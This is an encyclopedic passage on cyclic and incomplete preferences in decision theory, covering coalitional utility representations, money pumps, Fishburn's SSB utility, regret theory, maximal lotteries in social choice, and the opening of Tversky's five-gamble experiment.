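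These selves are an interpretation of the formula, and the theorem doesn't depend on anyone having them. In the version they published in 2019, Hara and colleagues recommend the theory especially for cases where the decision-maker is actually a group of people, because such groups routinely violate transitivity.

The proof forms a coalition for every pair of lotteries r and s such that r is not at least as good as s. The coalition contains all the utility functions that rank s strictly above r, so it blocks r in favour of s. To show that no coalition blocks a preference the person has, suppose p is at least as good as q, and take the coalition formed for any such r and s. Then r − s cannot be a positive multiple of p − q, because independence would make r at least as good as s. A flat surface therefore separates r − s from the ray through p − q. This surface corresponds to a utility function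 that ranks s strictly above r but p at least as high as q. That function belongs to the coalition, so the coalition does not block p in favour of q.

Leonetti proved the same result for lotteries with finitely many prizes from any set of outcomes. This includes uncountable sets, for which the multi-utility theorem fails.

If preferences are also continuous, one can choose the coalitions so that every minimum and maximum exists. Writing E(u, p) for the expected utility of p under u, the condition becomes

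p is at least as good as q exactly when min over U in 𝒰 of max over u in U of [E(u, p) − E(u, q)] ≥ 0.

Only the sign of this number matters, and each function compares p with q on its own scale, so multiplying one function by ten changes no preference. Under the worst-score rule for choosing between law and the clarinet, the same change could reverse a preference.

There is also a maxmin version, in which p is at least as good as q when every utility function in at least one coalition gives p at least as much expected utility as q. Any preference with one kind of representation also has the other, but usually with different coalitions.

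### Three selves in a cycle

Suppose there are three outcomes and three selves with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Self 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The person follows majority rule among three selves, and the coalitions are the three pairs of selves. A pair blocks a choice only if both members object, so p is at least as good as q unless at least two selves strictly prefer q.

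Choosing A over B changes the three selves' utilities by +0.5, −1 and +0.5. Every pair contains a self who gains 0.5, so the formula gives 0.5 and A is at least as good as B. Choosing B over A changes them by −0.5, +1 and −0.5. Selves 1 and 3 both lose 0.5, so the formula gives −0.5 and B is not at least as good as A. The person therefore strictly prefers A to B, and the same calculation shows that they strictly prefer B to C and C to A. The selves rank the options as Condorcet's three voters do, and their utilities let them vote on lotteries too.

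No lottery is best for this person. Three small changes each please two selves:

- moving probability from C to B pleases selves 1 and 2;
- moving probability from A to C pleases selves 2 and 3;
- moving probability from B to A pleases selves 1 and 3.

Every lottery gives some outcome a positive probability, so at least one of these changes is always possible. With equal chances of A, B and C, for instance, each self has an expected utility of 0.5. Moving a probability of 0.1 from C to B raises the expected utility of selves 1 and 2 to 0.55 and lowers that of self 3 to 0.4.

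When every outcome lies on a cycle, the independence axiom rules out a best lottery. Under that axiom, replacing a prize with one the person prefers always improves a lottery, and every prize on a cycle has another that the person prefers to it. A theory that gives up independence, such as Peter Fishburn's SSB utility, can have a best lottery in the same situation.

Cycles can also appear among lotteries when the sure outcomes have an ordinary ranking. This happens under the same majority rule if the utilities of A, B and C are (0, 3, −1) for self 1, (0, −1, 3) for self 2 and (0, −1, −1) for self 3. Two selves prefer A to B, and two prefer A to C. One self prefers B to C, one prefers C to B, and one is indifferent. The person therefore ranks A first and is indifferent between B and C. This ranking is transitive, but a coin toss between B and C gives selves 1 and 2 an expected utility of 1,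 so the person prefers the toss to A. Replacing C with A in the toss is a second strict improvement, and replacing B with A is a third, which brings the person back to A.

An experimenter who asked only about sure outcomes would miss this cycle. The person also violates Lederman's negative dominance axiom more blatantly than the person choosing a career did, because they prefer the toss to A even though they strictly prefer A to both possible results of the toss.

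### Adding the other axioms

Each further axiom restricts which coalitions one needs.

If preferences are complete, one can choose the coalitions so that any two share a member. Conversely, this overlap makes preferences complete. If one coalition unanimously prefers q to p, no other coalition can unanimously prefer p to q, because the two share a member. So q is at least as good as p.

The converse uses the coalitions from the proof above. Take the coalition of functions that rank s₁ above r₁ and the coalition of those that rank s₂ above r₂. With complete preferences, the person strictly prefers s₁ to r₁ and s₂ to r₂. Since no coalition blocks a preference the person has, the first coalition contains a function that ranks s₂ at least as high as r₂, and the second contains one that ranks s₁ at least as high as r₁. The average of these two functions ranks s₁ strictly above r₁ and s₂ strictly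 above r₂, so it belongs to both coalitions.

If preferences are acyclic as well as complete and continuous, the coalitions can be chosen so that they all contain one utility function v. One lottery is then strictly preferred to another only if it has higher expected utility under v. Expected utility under v therefore falls at each step down a chain of strict preferences, so the chain cannot return to its start.

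One can construct v from the directions of strict improvement. If some weighted sum of these directions were zero, one could make the changes one at a time from a suitable lottery and return to it through strict preferences alone. Acyclicity rules this out, so some flat surface has all the directions of improvement on one side, and that surface gives v. In the three-selves example no such surface exists, because the three changes that a majority prefers add up to zero. The function v resembles Aumann's one-way utility.

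If the person's preferences are also quasitransitive, a single coalition is enough. The person strictly prefers p to q when all its members rank p above q, and considers p at least as good as q when at least one member ranks p at least as high as q. Hara and colleagues showed that, for complete and continuous preferences that satisfy independence, quasitransitivity is equivalent to a simpler condition, that a person who strictly prefers each of two lotteries to a third also strictly prefers a coin toss between the two to the third.

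In the multi-utility theorem, every coalition has one member, so each utility function has its own veto. When all the axioms hold, there is only one coalition, and its only member is von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function.

| Axioms in addition to independence and reflexivity | Coalitions |
|---|---|
| None | No restriction |
| Continuity | No restriction on who belongs, and the min-max formula applies |
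| Completeness | Any two share a member |
| Completeness, continuity, acyclicity | All share a member |
| Completeness, continuity, quasitransitivity | One coalition |
| Transitivity, continuity | One member each |
| Completeness, transitivity, continuity | One coalition with one member |

Preferences that are complete and transitive but not continuous can be represented instead by a list of utilities in order of priority, as Hausner and Wendel found in 1952. For instance, someone who would not accept any chance of death for any amount of money compares the chances of death first and considers money only to break ties. In their working paper, Hara and colleagues left open what acyclic or quasitransitive preferences look like without completeness.

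### Justifiable preferences

In 2011, Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied a version of the one-coalition rule that uses a set of beliefs instead of a set of utilities. They called the preferences justifiable because one option is at least as good as another if at least one belief in the set supports that ranking. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes this as the opposite of Bewley's unanimity rule. Bewley's rule is transitive but can leave options unranked, while the justifiable rule ranks every pair but can violate transitivity.

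Both rules can use the same two scales for law and the clarinet, and both then give a strict preference for the better-paid legal career over the ordinary one. The unanimity rule leaves music unranked against both legal careers, while the justifiable rule makes the person indifferent between music and either one. As with the coffee drinker, the small-improvement test cannot detect this difference. Strict preferences alone cannot distinguish the two rules, except in borderline cases where the options tie on one scale.

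A gambling example shows how transitivity fails. One self values money in proportion to the amount, and the other in proportion to the amount squared. The first self finds a sure $50 exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The second prefers that gamble to a sure $60. So $50 is at least as good as the gamble, and the gamble is at least as good as $60, yet both selves prefer $60 to $50.

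Nakamura and Yanagita examine a weak form of transitivity that excludes this pattern. If one constant option is at least as good as an uncertain option, which is in turn at least as good as a second constant option, then the first constant option must be at least as good as the second. They start with a person who has several sets of beliefs, and compute two verdicts on whether f is at least as good as g:

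- some set contains only beliefs that support f;
- every set contains at least one belief that supports f.

They proved that completeness corresponds to accepting f when either verdict is favourable, and that the weak form of transitivity corresponds to requiring both. Completeness thus makes the person readier to call one option at least as good as another, while the weak form of transitivity makes them more reluctant. A person who satisfies both conditions accepts f when the average of the margins by which the two comparisons favour it is at least zero.

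Familiar conclusions about investing can also fail when indifference is intransitive. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse investor who is indifferent between several assets finds any mixture of them at least as good as each asset alone. Hara and colleagues show that, under a broad class of risk-averse preferences without transitivity, this still holds for two assets but can fail for three.

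In their example, scaled to dollars, the first asset pays $12.50 for certain. The second pays $50 with probability 5/8. The third pays $100 with probability 3/8, and only when the second also pays. One self is risk-averse and ranks the assets in that order. The other cares only about the average payment and ranks them in the opposite order, so the investor is indifferent between any two. But both selves prefer the second asset to a portfolio with one third in the first and two thirds in the third. The second asset's expected utility is 0.446 for the risk-averse self and 0.313 for the other, compared with 0.417 and 0.292 for the portfolio. The same preference holds if the portfolio also includes a little of the second asset, so diversifying across all three can make this investor worse off.

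### Best options and equilibria without transitivity

Acyclic preferences are much easier to act on than cyclic ones. If a person's preferences are complete, continuous and acyclic, and satisfy independence, then the person finds some sure outcome at least as good as every lottery over the available outcomes.

No lottery has a higher expected utility under v than the outcome with the highest v, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of v over its prizes. Since v belongs to every coalition, no coalition can unanimously prefer another lottery to that outcome.

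With transitive preferences, this result is obvious, because the person picks the best sure outcome and independence implies that no mixture of sure outcomes is better. That argument fails without transitivity. In the earlier example, where the cycle appeared only among lotteries, the person ranked A first among the sure outcomes but preferred a coin toss between the other two to A. The condition therefore has to exclude cycles among lotteries as well as among sure outcomes.

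In a Nash equilibrium, no player can obtain an outcome they prefer by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players maximise expected utility and can randomise. Hara and colleagues used the same function v to extend this result to players with acyclic preferences. They assign each player the function v shared by that player's coalitions, then apply Nash's theorem to these functions. At the resulting equilibrium, no player can raise their own v by changing only their own strategy, so none of their coalitions unanimously favours a change.

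With cyclic preferences, an equilibrium may not exist. If the person with three selves has to choose A, B or C, then for every choice, including a random one, there is another they prefer. But Hara (2022) proved in *Coalitional strategic games* that an equilibrium always exists if each player has only two pure strategies, even if their preferences are cyclic. With the other players' strategies fixed, a player with two strategies can only shift probability towards one or the other. By independence, which direction the player prefers doesn't depend on the size of the shift, so the player's own options can't form a cycle.

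### Preference reversals without a cycle

In a preference reversal, a person chooses one bet over another but demands a lower price to sell the bet they chose. Typically they choose a high chance of a small prize and put the higher price on a low chance of a large prize. Many people do this in experiments, and they appear to have cyclic preferences or no stable preferences at all.

Hara and colleagues found, to their surprise, that acyclic preferences can produce it even if they are complete and continuous, satisfy independence, and always favour more money. Their construction uses three utility functions, u, v and w, and two coalitions, {u, v} and {v, w}. In a version with simple numbers, the safer bet is an 80% chance of $10, and the riskier bet is a 20% chance of $50. For each function, the table gives the sure amount that is exactly as good as each bet.

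| Function | 80% chance of $10 | 20% chance of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| u | $8 | $4 |
| v | $1 | $0.50 |
| w | $2 | $15 |

The person strictly prefers the safer bet because both u and v rank it higher. A bet's selling price is the amount above which the person strictly prefers cash, which requires every member of some coalition to rank the cash higher. For the safer bet, this happens above $8 for {u, v} and above $2 for {v, w}, so the price is $2. For the riskier bet, the thresholds are $4 for {u, v} and $15 for {v, w}, so the price is $4, twice that of the bet the person prefers.

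Suppose someone offers this person $3. They strictly prefer $3 to the safer bet and the safer bet to the riskier one, but they are indifferent between $3 and the riskier bet. There is no cycle of strict preferences, because v belongs to both coalitions. But the preferences are not quasitransitive, and reversals of this kind can occur only when quasitransitivity fails. If a person with quasitransitive preferences prefers one bet to another, they prefer a sum of money to the second bet whenever they prefer it to the first, so the first cannot have the lower price.

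Experimenters often measure preferences by asking people to price bets and ranking the bets by price. In this example, that method gives the wrong ranking, even though the person can still choose a best option from any finite set. The example does not show that intransitivity causes the reversals seen in experiments, because violations of independence can also produce them. Fishburn's SSB utility explains the reversals by weakening both transitivity and independence.

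### The money pump against cycles

People with acyclic preferences are also safe from the strict form of the money pump, in which the person wants every trade. The stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so she is vulnerable to it, but she can avoid the three paid swaps by looking ahead and refusing the first.

Foresight does not protect her from every sequence of offers. Suppose she owns A and knows that a dealer will make up to three offers:

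1. She can pay ten cents to keep A and end the dealing.
2. If she declines, she can swap A for B and end the dealing.
3. If she declines again, she can swap A for C.

She would keep A for nothing if she declined all three offers. But she reasons backwards from the last offer. At that offer she would take C, which she prefers to A. So at the second offer she would be choosing between B now and C later, and she would take B. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between A for ten cents and B for nothing. She prefers A to B by more than ten cents, so she pays to keep a stamp she already owns.

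One reply is that a rational person can make a plan and keep to it, an idea the philosopher Edward McClennen developed as "resolute choice". The collector would resolve to decline every offer. But at the last offer she has to refuse C, although she prefers it to A, and she would also prefer a plan that ends with C. Her preferences do rule out paying for A when she could have it free, and a resolute person can at least avoid that loss.

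Another reply is that a preference between two options need not determine what to choose when a third is involved. Someone might prefer C to A when those are the only options, but keep A after turning down B because they would regret taking C instead of B. "C after turning down B" would then be a different outcome from plain C, and the apparent cycle would disappear. But if every difference in history creates a new outcome, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity, making the axiom empty. To avoid this, John Broome distinguishes two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

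When a group loses money because majority rule gives it cyclic preferences, the loss does not show that any member is irrational. Suppose the three selves pay a small fee for each swap, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. Two selves favour each swap, and none votes against its own preferences, but all three end up with the outcome they started with and less money. The loss gives the group a reason to change how it decides, perhaps by limiting how often it can reopen a question.

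The money pump also works on the person whose cycle appears only among lotteries, though their ranking of sure outcomes doesn't reveal this. They would pay to exchange A for a coin toss between B and C, then pay to replace C with A, then pay to replace B with A, which leaves them with A again.

### How much the theorem predicts

The general representation fits every reflexive preference that satisfies independence, so it adds no restriction beyond independence. The proof forms a separate coalition for every judgement of "at least as good" that the person does not make, which amounts to listing the preferences in another notation. Without lotteries, even the independence restriction disappears, and coalitions of ordinary utility functions can represent any reflexive relation, according to a theorem of Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok cited in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*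 (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2019).

Someone's choices also don't establish that they have particular selves. Leonetti shows that, in the general form, two collections of coalitions can represent the same preferences only if they contain coalitions that block exactly the same comparisons. This result places little restriction on who belongs to the coalitions. For instance, the infinitely many coalitions in the general proof also represent the preferences of the person with three selves. Preferences determine much more in the one-coalition case, where the set of utilities is about as unique as in the multi-utility theorem.

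If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, independence implies that the cycle must remain when each option is replaced by a 10% chance of that outcome and a 90% chance of nothing. Allais's example gives reason to doubt this prediction, because many people's preferences in it change when the same lottery tickets lose their prizes under both options.

Restricting the coalitions adds more predictions. Aguiar and colleagues study shoppers who choose bundles of goods at different prices, and use the maxmin version of the representation. They prove that overlapping coalitions of increasing utility functions can explain a shopper's purchases if and only if the purchases contain no direct reversal. In a direct reversal, the shopper buys one bundle when another is affordable, and later buys the other when the first is strictly cheaper. The purchases can still contain longer cycles.

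The justifiable rule, by contrast, allows direct reversals in this setting, because different selves can justify different purchases. The exceptions are special cases where the rule behaves like an ordinary utility function. Purchase data could therefore help distinguish a shopper with justifiable preferences from one whose selves vote by majority.

Excluding longer cycles requires more overlap between coalitions. Aguiar and colleagues measure overlap by the smallest number of coalitions that have no member in common. For the three pairs of selves this number is three, which excludes direct reversals but allows three-step cycles. If a preference instead needs the support of three selves out of four, any three coalitions share a member, so the number rises to four and three-step cycles are excluded too. Stricter voting rules reduce cycles but leave more preferences missing. For example, when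 the four selves split two against two, the shopper has no preference in either direction.

A model can fit all past purchases and still make no prediction for the next one. In one example, a shopper makes three trips to buy three goods and spends $22 each time. At each trip's prices, the bundles bought on the other two trips would have cost $13 and $25, and the three choices form a cycle without a direct reversal. Suppose that on a fourth trip each price is the average of its three earlier values and the shopper again has $22. Each earlier bundle now costs $20, and every bundle the shopper can afford was also affordable on at least one earlier trip. Any purchase that uses the whole budget would therefore create a direct reversal with an earlier one, so no model of this kind that explains the first three trips has a best bundle for the fourth. Aguiar and colleagues proved that a consistent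 prediction always exists if the data contain no cycles with as many purchases as there are goods or fewer, which here means three or fewer.

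## Theorems on cyclic preferences that give up the independence axiom

Under the coalitional representation, which keeps independence, a person with cyclic preferences may have no best lottery. The American decision theorist Peter Fishburn gave up both independence and transitivity but kept enough structure to guarantee that a best lottery exists. His theory uses a function of two lotteries that measures how strongly the person prefers the first to the second, instead of giving each lottery its own utility.

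### A utility for pairs of lotteries

Write φ(p, q) for this function. The person prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive, prefers q to p when it is negative, and is indifferent when it is zero. The function has two properties:

- Skew-symmetry: φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p).
- Bilinearity: φ is linear in each lottery, so a coin toss between p and r, compared with q, has the average of the values φ(p, q) and φ(r, q).

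SSB utility is short for "skew-symmetric bilinear" utility. In *Nontransitive Preferences*, Fishburn credits Germain Kreweras with first describing the representation in 1961. Fishburn published his axioms for it in 1982.

With finitely many outcomes, a table of values for pairs of sure outcomes determines everything else:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(a)·q(b)·φ(a, b), summed over all pairs of outcomes a and b.

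To compute it, imagine drawing one outcome from each lottery, independently, and averaging the values of the pairs that come up. The table has zeros on its diagonal, and each entry below the diagonal is minus its mirror image above, so three outcomes need only three numbers. For a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all with equal strength, the table is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
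| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The only change to the table that preserves all preferences over lotteries is multiplying every entry by the same positive number. Because φ assigns a number to every pair, SSB utility can represent a missing preference only as a tie.

### The axioms

Fishburn's original axioms are somewhat technical. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) proves that a preference has an SSB representation exactly when it satisfies three simpler axioms.

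- Continuity: a strict preference survives any small enough change to either lottery.
- Convexity: if the person prefers both q and r to p, they also prefer every mixture of q and r to p. The same holds with "at least as good as", "worse than" or "no better than" in place of "prefers".
- Symmetry: suppose q ties with a coin toss between p and r, and a lottery giving p with probability λ and r otherwise ties with a coin toss between p and q. Then the second tie must also hold with p and r swapped throughout.

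Convexity is weaker than independence because it covers mixing only one side of a comparison, whereas independence covers mixing both sides with the same third lottery.

Expected utility illustrates the symmetry axiom. If p, q and r have utilities 2, 1 and 0, then q is worth the same as a fair coin toss between p and r. A 3/4 chance of p, with r otherwise, is worth 1.5, as is a fair coin toss between p and q. When p and r are swapped, a 3/4 chance of r, with p otherwise, is worth 0.5, as is a fair coin toss between r and q. The idea behind the axiom is that a preference for p over q is exactly as strong as the dislike of q relative to p. Fishburn was unsure whether this was a testable hypothesis or closer to a convention.

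Someone who satisfies all three axioms and transitivity ranks each lottery by its expected utility divided by an expected weight, a rule the economist Chew Soo Hong called weighted linear utility. Their preferences can violate independence but have no cycles.

### What independence would add

The person in the table prefers A to B. Now mix each of them half and half with C. The value of the new comparison is

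φ(½A + ½C, ½B + ½C) = ¼[φ(A, B) + φ(A, C) + φ(C, B) + φ(C, C)] = ¼(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −¼.

Mixing in C reverses the preference between A and B. Of the four equally likely pairs of draws, the first mixture wins one (A against B), loses two (A against C and C against B), and ties one (C against C). With other proportions, the preference reverses when C makes up more than a third of each mixture.

The same calculation works for any three lotteries. Let T be the total around the loop, φ(p, q) + φ(q, r) + φ(r, p). Mixing each of p and q half and half with r changes φ(p, q) to ¼[2φ(p, q) − T]. If T is always zero, mixing never changes the sign and independence holds.

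If T is not zero for some p, q and r, independence fails somewhere. The mixtures of the three can be drawn as points of a triangle. For any three points in it, the total around their loop is, up to sign, T times the share of the triangle's area that they span. Every point inside the triangle ties with all the points on some straight line through it. Two different points on such a line tie, but their total with a third point off the line is not zero, so mixing both with the third point breaks the tie.

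Independence therefore forces every total to be zero. Pick any lottery z and define u(p) = φ(p, z). Since φ(p, q) + φ(q, z) + φ(z, p) = 0,

φ(p, q) = φ(p, z) − φ(q, z) = u(p) − u(q).

This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility, and cycles are gone, because three positive numbers cannot add up to zero.

### Regret as a source of cycles

In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed that people attach value to pairs of outcomes because they anticipate regret. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* suggests that expected utility may appear to fail because money alone doesn't fully describe an outcome. Someone who learns that the other option would have paid more feels a loss, and may give up some money in advance to avoid that feeling.

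Regret theory compares two options state by state. A person chooses f over g when

Σ P(s)·φ(f(s), g(s)) > 0,

where P(s) is the probability of state s, and f(s) and g(s) are what the options pay in it. For someone averse to regret, one large gap counts for more than several small gaps with the same total. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, give axioms for a version in which each option can yield a lottery in each state.

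This rule coincides with SSB utility when the two options are statistically independent, as Brandl and Brandt note. The chance that f pays a while g pays b is then just p(a)·q(b), which is the weight in the SSB formula. When the same event settles both options, it matters which prizes line up. Fishburn gives an example with four equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
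|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| 2 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Option 1 pays $1,000 more than option 2 in three states and $3,000 less in the other. The same is true of 2 compared with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. A person who cares mostly about how often an option pays more prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. A person who cares mostly about avoiding the $3,000 shortfall has the reverse preferences. All four options are the same lottery, with an equal chance of each prize, so under SSB utility over lotteries, the person is indifferent between them.

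Regret theory's prediction for Allais's choices also depends on how the draws are arranged. If one ticket settles both options, the 66 shared tickets pay the same under each and contribute nothing, so the theory predicts the same preference in both choices. If each option has its own draw, regret can explain the reversal. Suppose the preference for $2,500 over $2,400 has strength 1, for $2,400 over nothing 34, and for $2,500 over nothing 36, where expected utility would require 1 + 34 = 35. The certain $2,400 then beats the gamble by 0.01 × 34 − 0.33 × 1 = 0.01, but in the second choice the $2,500 option wins by about 0.21.

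The theory can also produce preference reversals, as with the two bets used earlier, an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $50, played separately. Suppose the strength of preference between two sums of money is the square of the difference between their square roots. The person then chooses the safer bet over the riskier one (the value is 1.96), but sets a lower selling price for the safer bet ($4.44) than for the riskier one ($5.56). Unlike the reversal built from coalitions, this one involves a real cycle: the person prefers $5 to the safer bet, the safer bet to the riskier one, and the riskier one to $5.

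### A best lottery always exists

For the cycle among A, B and C, the lottery that gives each outcome a one-third chance scores ⅓(0 − 1 + 1) = 0 against A, and it also scores zero against B and C. Since φ is linear, this lottery ties with every lottery over the three outcomes. It is therefore a maximal lottery, meaning that the person prefers no other lottery to it.

No other lottery is maximal here. A lottery with probabilities a, b and c scores c − b against A, a − c against B, and b − a against C. These scores add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all three probabilities are equal.

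When the preferences in the cycle differ in strength, the maximal lottery gives each outcome a probability proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. If the preference for A over B has strength 4 and the other two preferences have strength 1, A and B each get a probability of 1/6 and C gets 2/3.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees a maximal lottery for any finite set of outcomes. The theorem is applied to a game in which two players choose lotteries p and q, and the second player pays the first φ(p, q).

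1. By the theorem, there is a number v such that the first player has a lottery p\* that earns at least v against everything, and the second has a lottery q\* that never pays out more than v.
2. Playing p\* against itself earns φ(p\*, p\*) = 0, so v cannot be above zero.
3. Playing q\* against itself pays out zero, so v cannot be below zero.
4. Hence v = 0, and φ(p\*, q) ≥ 0 for every q. The person prefers nothing to p\*.

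Linear programming finds such a lottery quickly. The lottery is an equilibrium strategy of the game, and Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, also aims for such a strategy. Hugo Sonnenschein showed more generally in 1971 that continuity and convexity alone guarantee a best element in every closed and bounded convex set. Brandl and Brandt add that choosing best elements from such sets is consistent in two standard senses. An option chosen from a large menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it, and an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the menu that combines them and includes all their mixtures.

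But a maximal lottery need not beat any other lottery. In *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) prove that, as a result, there may be no random assignment of objects that is both envy-free and efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Under expected utility, such an assignment always exists. Their example has three people and three objects. Two of the people prefer a to b and b to c. The third prefers b to a and a to c but is indifferent between b and c, so for this person an even chance of b or c ties with every lottery. If the third person held that lottery, they would not object to taking c for certain, which would let the other two divide a and b between them, but the third person would then envy the others.

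### Adding up the preferences of a group

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem of majority cycles extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule turns the members' rankings of three or more options into a transitive group ranking, never overrides a unanimous preference, and compares two options using only the members' views of those two. Then one member is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

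Brandl and Brandt avoid this result by letting the group choose lotteries and by dropping transitivity. They ask which rules meet Arrow's other conditions and treat all members equally when members can have a wide enough range of SSB preferences. With at least four options, such a rule can exist only if every entry in every member's table is 1, 0 or −1. Such a member prefers p to q when p is more likely than q to give the better outcome. With at least five options, the only such rule adds up the members' tables. In the sum, the entry for A against B is the number of members who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. For Condorcet's three voters, the sum is the table of ones and minus ones above, and the group's best lottery gives each option a probability of one third.

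Brandl and Brandt illustrate the rule with 100 delegates and four plans, A to D, for dividing a budget. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D loses heavily to A and C. The best mixture is 1/6 of A, 1/6 of B and 2/3 of C, which would put 25% of the budget into education, 26.7% into transport, 30% into health and 18.3% into the military. Removing D would not change this mixture.

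The rule ignores how strongly any individual member prefers one option to another. It also attributes cycles to members who have ordinary rankings of the options. For example, a member who ranks four options a, b, c, d from best to worst prefers c for certain to a 2/5 chance of a (with d otherwise), prefers that lottery to a 3/5 chance of b (with d otherwise), and prefers the lottery over b and d to c, because in each comparison the preferred choice is more likely to give the better outcome. If members must instead maximise expected utility, Brandl and Brandt find that equal treatment and Arrow's conditions are compatible only when each member sorts the options into two classes, in which case the rule amounts to approval voting.

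*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) derives maximal lotteries from two other conditions on a voting rule. First, if two separate electorates both choose the same lottery, their union should choose it too. Second, adding near-copies of an option should not change the other options' probabilities, and the copies should split the original's probability in the proportions that a vote among the copies alone would give. No rule that selects a set of winners meets both conditions, and among rules that return lotteries, only maximal lotteries do. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem from fractions of an electorate to finite numbers of voters. The maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd, and an option that beats every other by a majority gets probability 1.

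*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) also proves that a group of voters never gains overall by abstaining. Let p be the lottery chosen when the group votes, and p′ the one chosen when it abstains. The group's total value for p over p′ equals the whole electorate's value for p over p′ plus the other voters' value for p′ over p. Neither term can be negative, because p is maximal for the whole electorate and p′ is maximal for the other voters. Moulin had shown in 1988 that no rule without randomisation can both encourage participation in this way and always elect an option that beats every other when one exists.

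### Two ways to represent a cycle

| | Coalitions of utilities | SSB utility |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Always holds | Fails whenever there is a cycle |
| Best lottery over a finite set of outcomes | May not exist | Always exists |
| Missing preferences | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Uniqueness | Many different collections fit | Unique up to scale |

No theory could have the better entry in both of the first two rows for every cycle, because under independence, replacing a prize with a preferred one always improves a lottery. In SSB utility, if we replace A with C in the lottery that gives each outcome a one-third chance, the new lottery only ties with the original. The person with three selves and the person in the SSB table give the same answers about sure outcomes, so we can tell them apart only by asking about lotteries.

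One such question replaces each outcome with a 10% chance of it and nothing otherwise, which under independence leaves the cycle in place. Under SSB utility, the comparison of A with B becomes

0.01·φ(A, B) + 0.09·[φ(A, nothing) − φ(B, nothing)].

Suppose the person prefers A to nothing with strength 5, B with strength 6 and C with strength 7. With a 10% chance of each, B beats A by 0.08, C beats B by 0.08 and C beats A by 0.19, so the cycle becomes an ordinary ranking. The cycle remains only if the person likes A, B and C about equally well compared with nothing. As the chances shrink further, the person's choices approach those of someone maximising expected utility, with u(x) = φ(x, nothing).

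### Is randomising an answer to one person's cycle?

A lottery can be a fair compromise between people who want different things, but it seems an odd way to resolve a cycle in one person's preferences. If the stamp collector rolls a die and gets A, she still prefers C to A, so the cycle remains.

Brandl and Brandt reply that the money pump depends on making her choose between two stamps at a time. If she could choose among all the mixtures at the outset, she would take the maximal lottery, and no later offer would tempt her. That holds until she rolls the die. She then owns a particular stamp, and the dealer can offer her the one she prefers to it. The reply covers that moment only if she treats the roll as final, which takes the same resolve as keeping to one of McClennen's plans.

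Someone with cyclic preferences needs less resolve if she never has to end up with a single outcome. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig think a lottery would suit a presidential election poorly, but that colleagues choosing where to have lunch every day might welcome one. They also note that the probabilities can stand for shares of time or money. A collector could likewise display each of three stamps for a third of the year, though someone choosing a career has fewer chances to alternate. But if probabilities are read as shares, bilinearity rules out diminishing returns and any benefit from combining things, as Brandl and Brandt acknowledge for their budget example.

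Regret theorists can reply without a die, because in their theory, also, preferences between pairs need not determine the choice among three options. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden extend the theory to larger sets of options and show that a person with cyclic preferences between pairs does not go round the cycle forever and cannot be money-pumped into bankruptcy.

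Fishburn rejected the objection's assumption that cycles are faults to be corrected. He thought that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, and that most decision theorists' aversion to such preferences in individuals was unjustified.

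## Laboratory experiments on cyclic and missing preferences

It is hard to test in a laboratory whether people have cyclic preferences, because people often choose differently when offered the same two gambles again. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. They may have a stable cyclic preference and would give the same answers next week. They may have an ordinary ranking and have made a mistake on one question. Or they may have changed their mind partway through, so that their answers come from different rankings. Experimenters cannot distinguish these cases from three single choices, so they repeat each question, sometimes 20 times. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the repeated answers.

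### Tversky's five gambles

The best-known experiment is by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. Write P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y. Transitivity then becomes a condition on choice probabilities, called weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½.

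Someone with a fixed ranking satisfies this condition as long as they err less than half the time on every question. Tversky looked for violations with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. The difference in chance between a and e is harder to ignore, so he expected the same people to choose e over a.

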